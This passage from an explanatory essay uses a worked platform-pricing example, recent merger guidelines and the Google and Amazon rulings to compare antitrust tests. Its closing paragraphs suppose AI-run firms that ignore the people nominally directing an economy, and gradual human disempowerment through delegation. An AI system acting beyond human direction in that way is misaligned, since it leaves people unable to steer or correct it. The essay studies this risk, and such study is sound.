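At the lower price, the town buys 130 litres a day. The platform loses 26 units a day, or 9,490 in a year. By then the shops have stopped selling oat milk. The platform cuts its payment to producers from 1.2 to 0.9 units a litre and introduces its own brand. It now earns a profit of 0.1 units a litre, or 13 a day, and recovers its losses in two years without raising the price.

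| | Before the platform | First year | After the cut in payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to shoppers | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Litres sold a day | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| Shoppers' gain from buying oat milk, a day | 360 | 422.5 | 422.5 |
| Producers' income per litre | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Platform's profit, a day | – | −26 | 13 |

The platform does well on price and output. Shoppers gain an extra 62.5 units a day, and output rises by 8 per cent. A shop that had gone out of business could sue for predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out rivals. But since 1993, the Supreme Court has required the plaintiff to show that the firm's prices were below cost and that it was likely to recover its losses later by charging more than a competitive price. The shop could prove the first but not the second, because the platform recovers its losses from producers.

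A careful consumer welfare analysis might still detect the problem eventually. Hovenkamp's version of the standard also protects suppliers and workers when a firm's conduct reduces output. If some producers stopped producing and sales fell to 110 litres, the price would rise to 2.5 and a court would have grounds to act, but the shops would be long gone by then.

Khan proposes looking at five features of a market instead:

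| Feature | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|
| Barriers to entry | A new seller would need a delivery network and money to cover early losses |
| Conflicts of interest | The platform's own brand competes with the producers it serves |
| Gatekeepers | Producers have no other way to reach shoppers |
| Control over data | The platform sees every producer's sales |
| Bargaining power | Producers had to accept a 25 per cent cut in payments |

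An investigator using this test would object to the platform, and could do so before any price rose. But the test doesn't settle what to do if only two of the five features are present. It also doesn't help a judge decide whether to bring back the shops if doing so would leave shoppers 62.5 units a day worse off. The town's producers and shopkeepers might well answer that question differently from everyone else.

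### Guidelines and rulings up to 2026

The newest merger guidelines give more weight to market structure than those of the 1980s. Under the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023), officials ask whether a merger may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, which is the wording of the law itself. They presume harm if the merged firm would have more than 30 per cent of a market and the merger would raise a standard index of concentration by more than 100 points. The index is the sum of all firms' squared market shares, so a merger between firms with shares of a and b per cent raises it by

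(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

A merger of firms with market shares of 20 and 15 per cent would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by 600 points, and officials would presume harm without first predicting a price increase. They also ask whether the merged firm could cut rivals off from something they need to compete. Firms can try to rebut the presumption, and courts don't have to follow the merger guidelines.

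The change is smaller than it may seem. In *Two Bridges Too Far*, the economist Gregory Werden argued that most of the 2023 draft could be read as variations on earlier guidelines. Global Legal Post reports that the agencies kept the guidelines when Donald Trump returned to office, and describes current enforcement as friendly to mergers.

In monopoly cases, judges use a test that combines both concerns. Under a 2001 appeals court ruling against Microsoft, a monopolist's conduct is illegal if it harms the competitive process and thereby harms consumers. Being large or powerful isn't illegal by itself. Federal judges found in 2024 that Google had broken the law in internet search, and in 2025 that it had done so in advertising technology.

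Neither ruling led to a breakup. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema let Google keep its whole advertising technology business, calling the sale of part of it "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). Google must instead relax some of its rules and accept a monitor (Hale, 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*). Websites that depend on Google for advertising will therefore continue to do so, but with more legal protection.

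Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has now failed in all three of its attempts to break up large technology companies, and that trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. In the Google search case, both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December. Google argues that a firm never breaks antitrust law by competing on merit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

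The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, when Khan was its chair. She had warned about low prices in her article, but the FTC accused Amazon of keeping prices high, partly by punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. Although Khan rejected the consumer welfare standard, she had good reason to bring a case that would satisfy it.

### How the choice of test affected decisions

Concerns that the test left out tended to disappear from decisions. Khan notes that the agencies did not challenge any merger between a firm and its supplier or distributor during Ronald Reagan's presidency, although courts had regularly blocked such mergers in the 1960s. Successful predatory pricing cases also became rare after 1993. Lawyers had little to gain from proving that people depended on powerful firms, even though nobody had shown that such dependence was harmless.

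The measure may be only partly to blame. Hovenkamp thinks few cases have turned on which welfare test a court used. In his view, it mattered more that Bork doubted most claims of harm and wanted courts to assume, without proof, that firms' practices made them more efficient. A measure of human influence will face the same problem. If officials assume that people can still redirect an economy until someone proves otherwise, they may never act on the measure, even if it is accurate.

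The narrower standard did not prevent political favouritism either. *Antitrust Policy After Trump* (2026), a post on Hovenkamp's newsletter, criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for protecting special interests, and describes White House interference in a merger case involving Hewlett Packard. A vaguer test would probably make this worse, because officials could more easily find a respectable reason for helping a friend. Honest firms would also find it harder to know in advance what is legal, which is a practical problem with the vagueness that sceptics see in the idea of influence.

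Antitrust law offers one way to reduce the vagueness. Nachbar (2026), in *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement*, observes that courts only have to measure how a particular act changes competition, not how much competition a market has. Similarly, if the firms in Economy A abolished shareholder votes, an investigator could conclude that people had lost influence without calculating how much they had before.

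The comparison with AI has limits, because antitrust law deals with power among people and the firms they run. Douglas wanted power scattered into many hands, and he could assume those hands were human. Suppose a thousand AI-run firms in Economy B compete fiercely and none has more than 1 per cent of any market. Prices are low, and no firm depends on a dominant platform. The economy would pass both Bork's test and Khan's, but the hundred people still couldn't move any of the 1,650 units to hospitals. Breaking up the firms wouldn't help, because the new firms would ignore them too.

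Antitrust cases also need a defendant who has done something specific, such as buying a rival or signing an exclusive contract. If people lose influence through many separate decisions to delegate work, as Kulveit and his co-authors fear, a court might find nothing to prohibit in any of those decisions.
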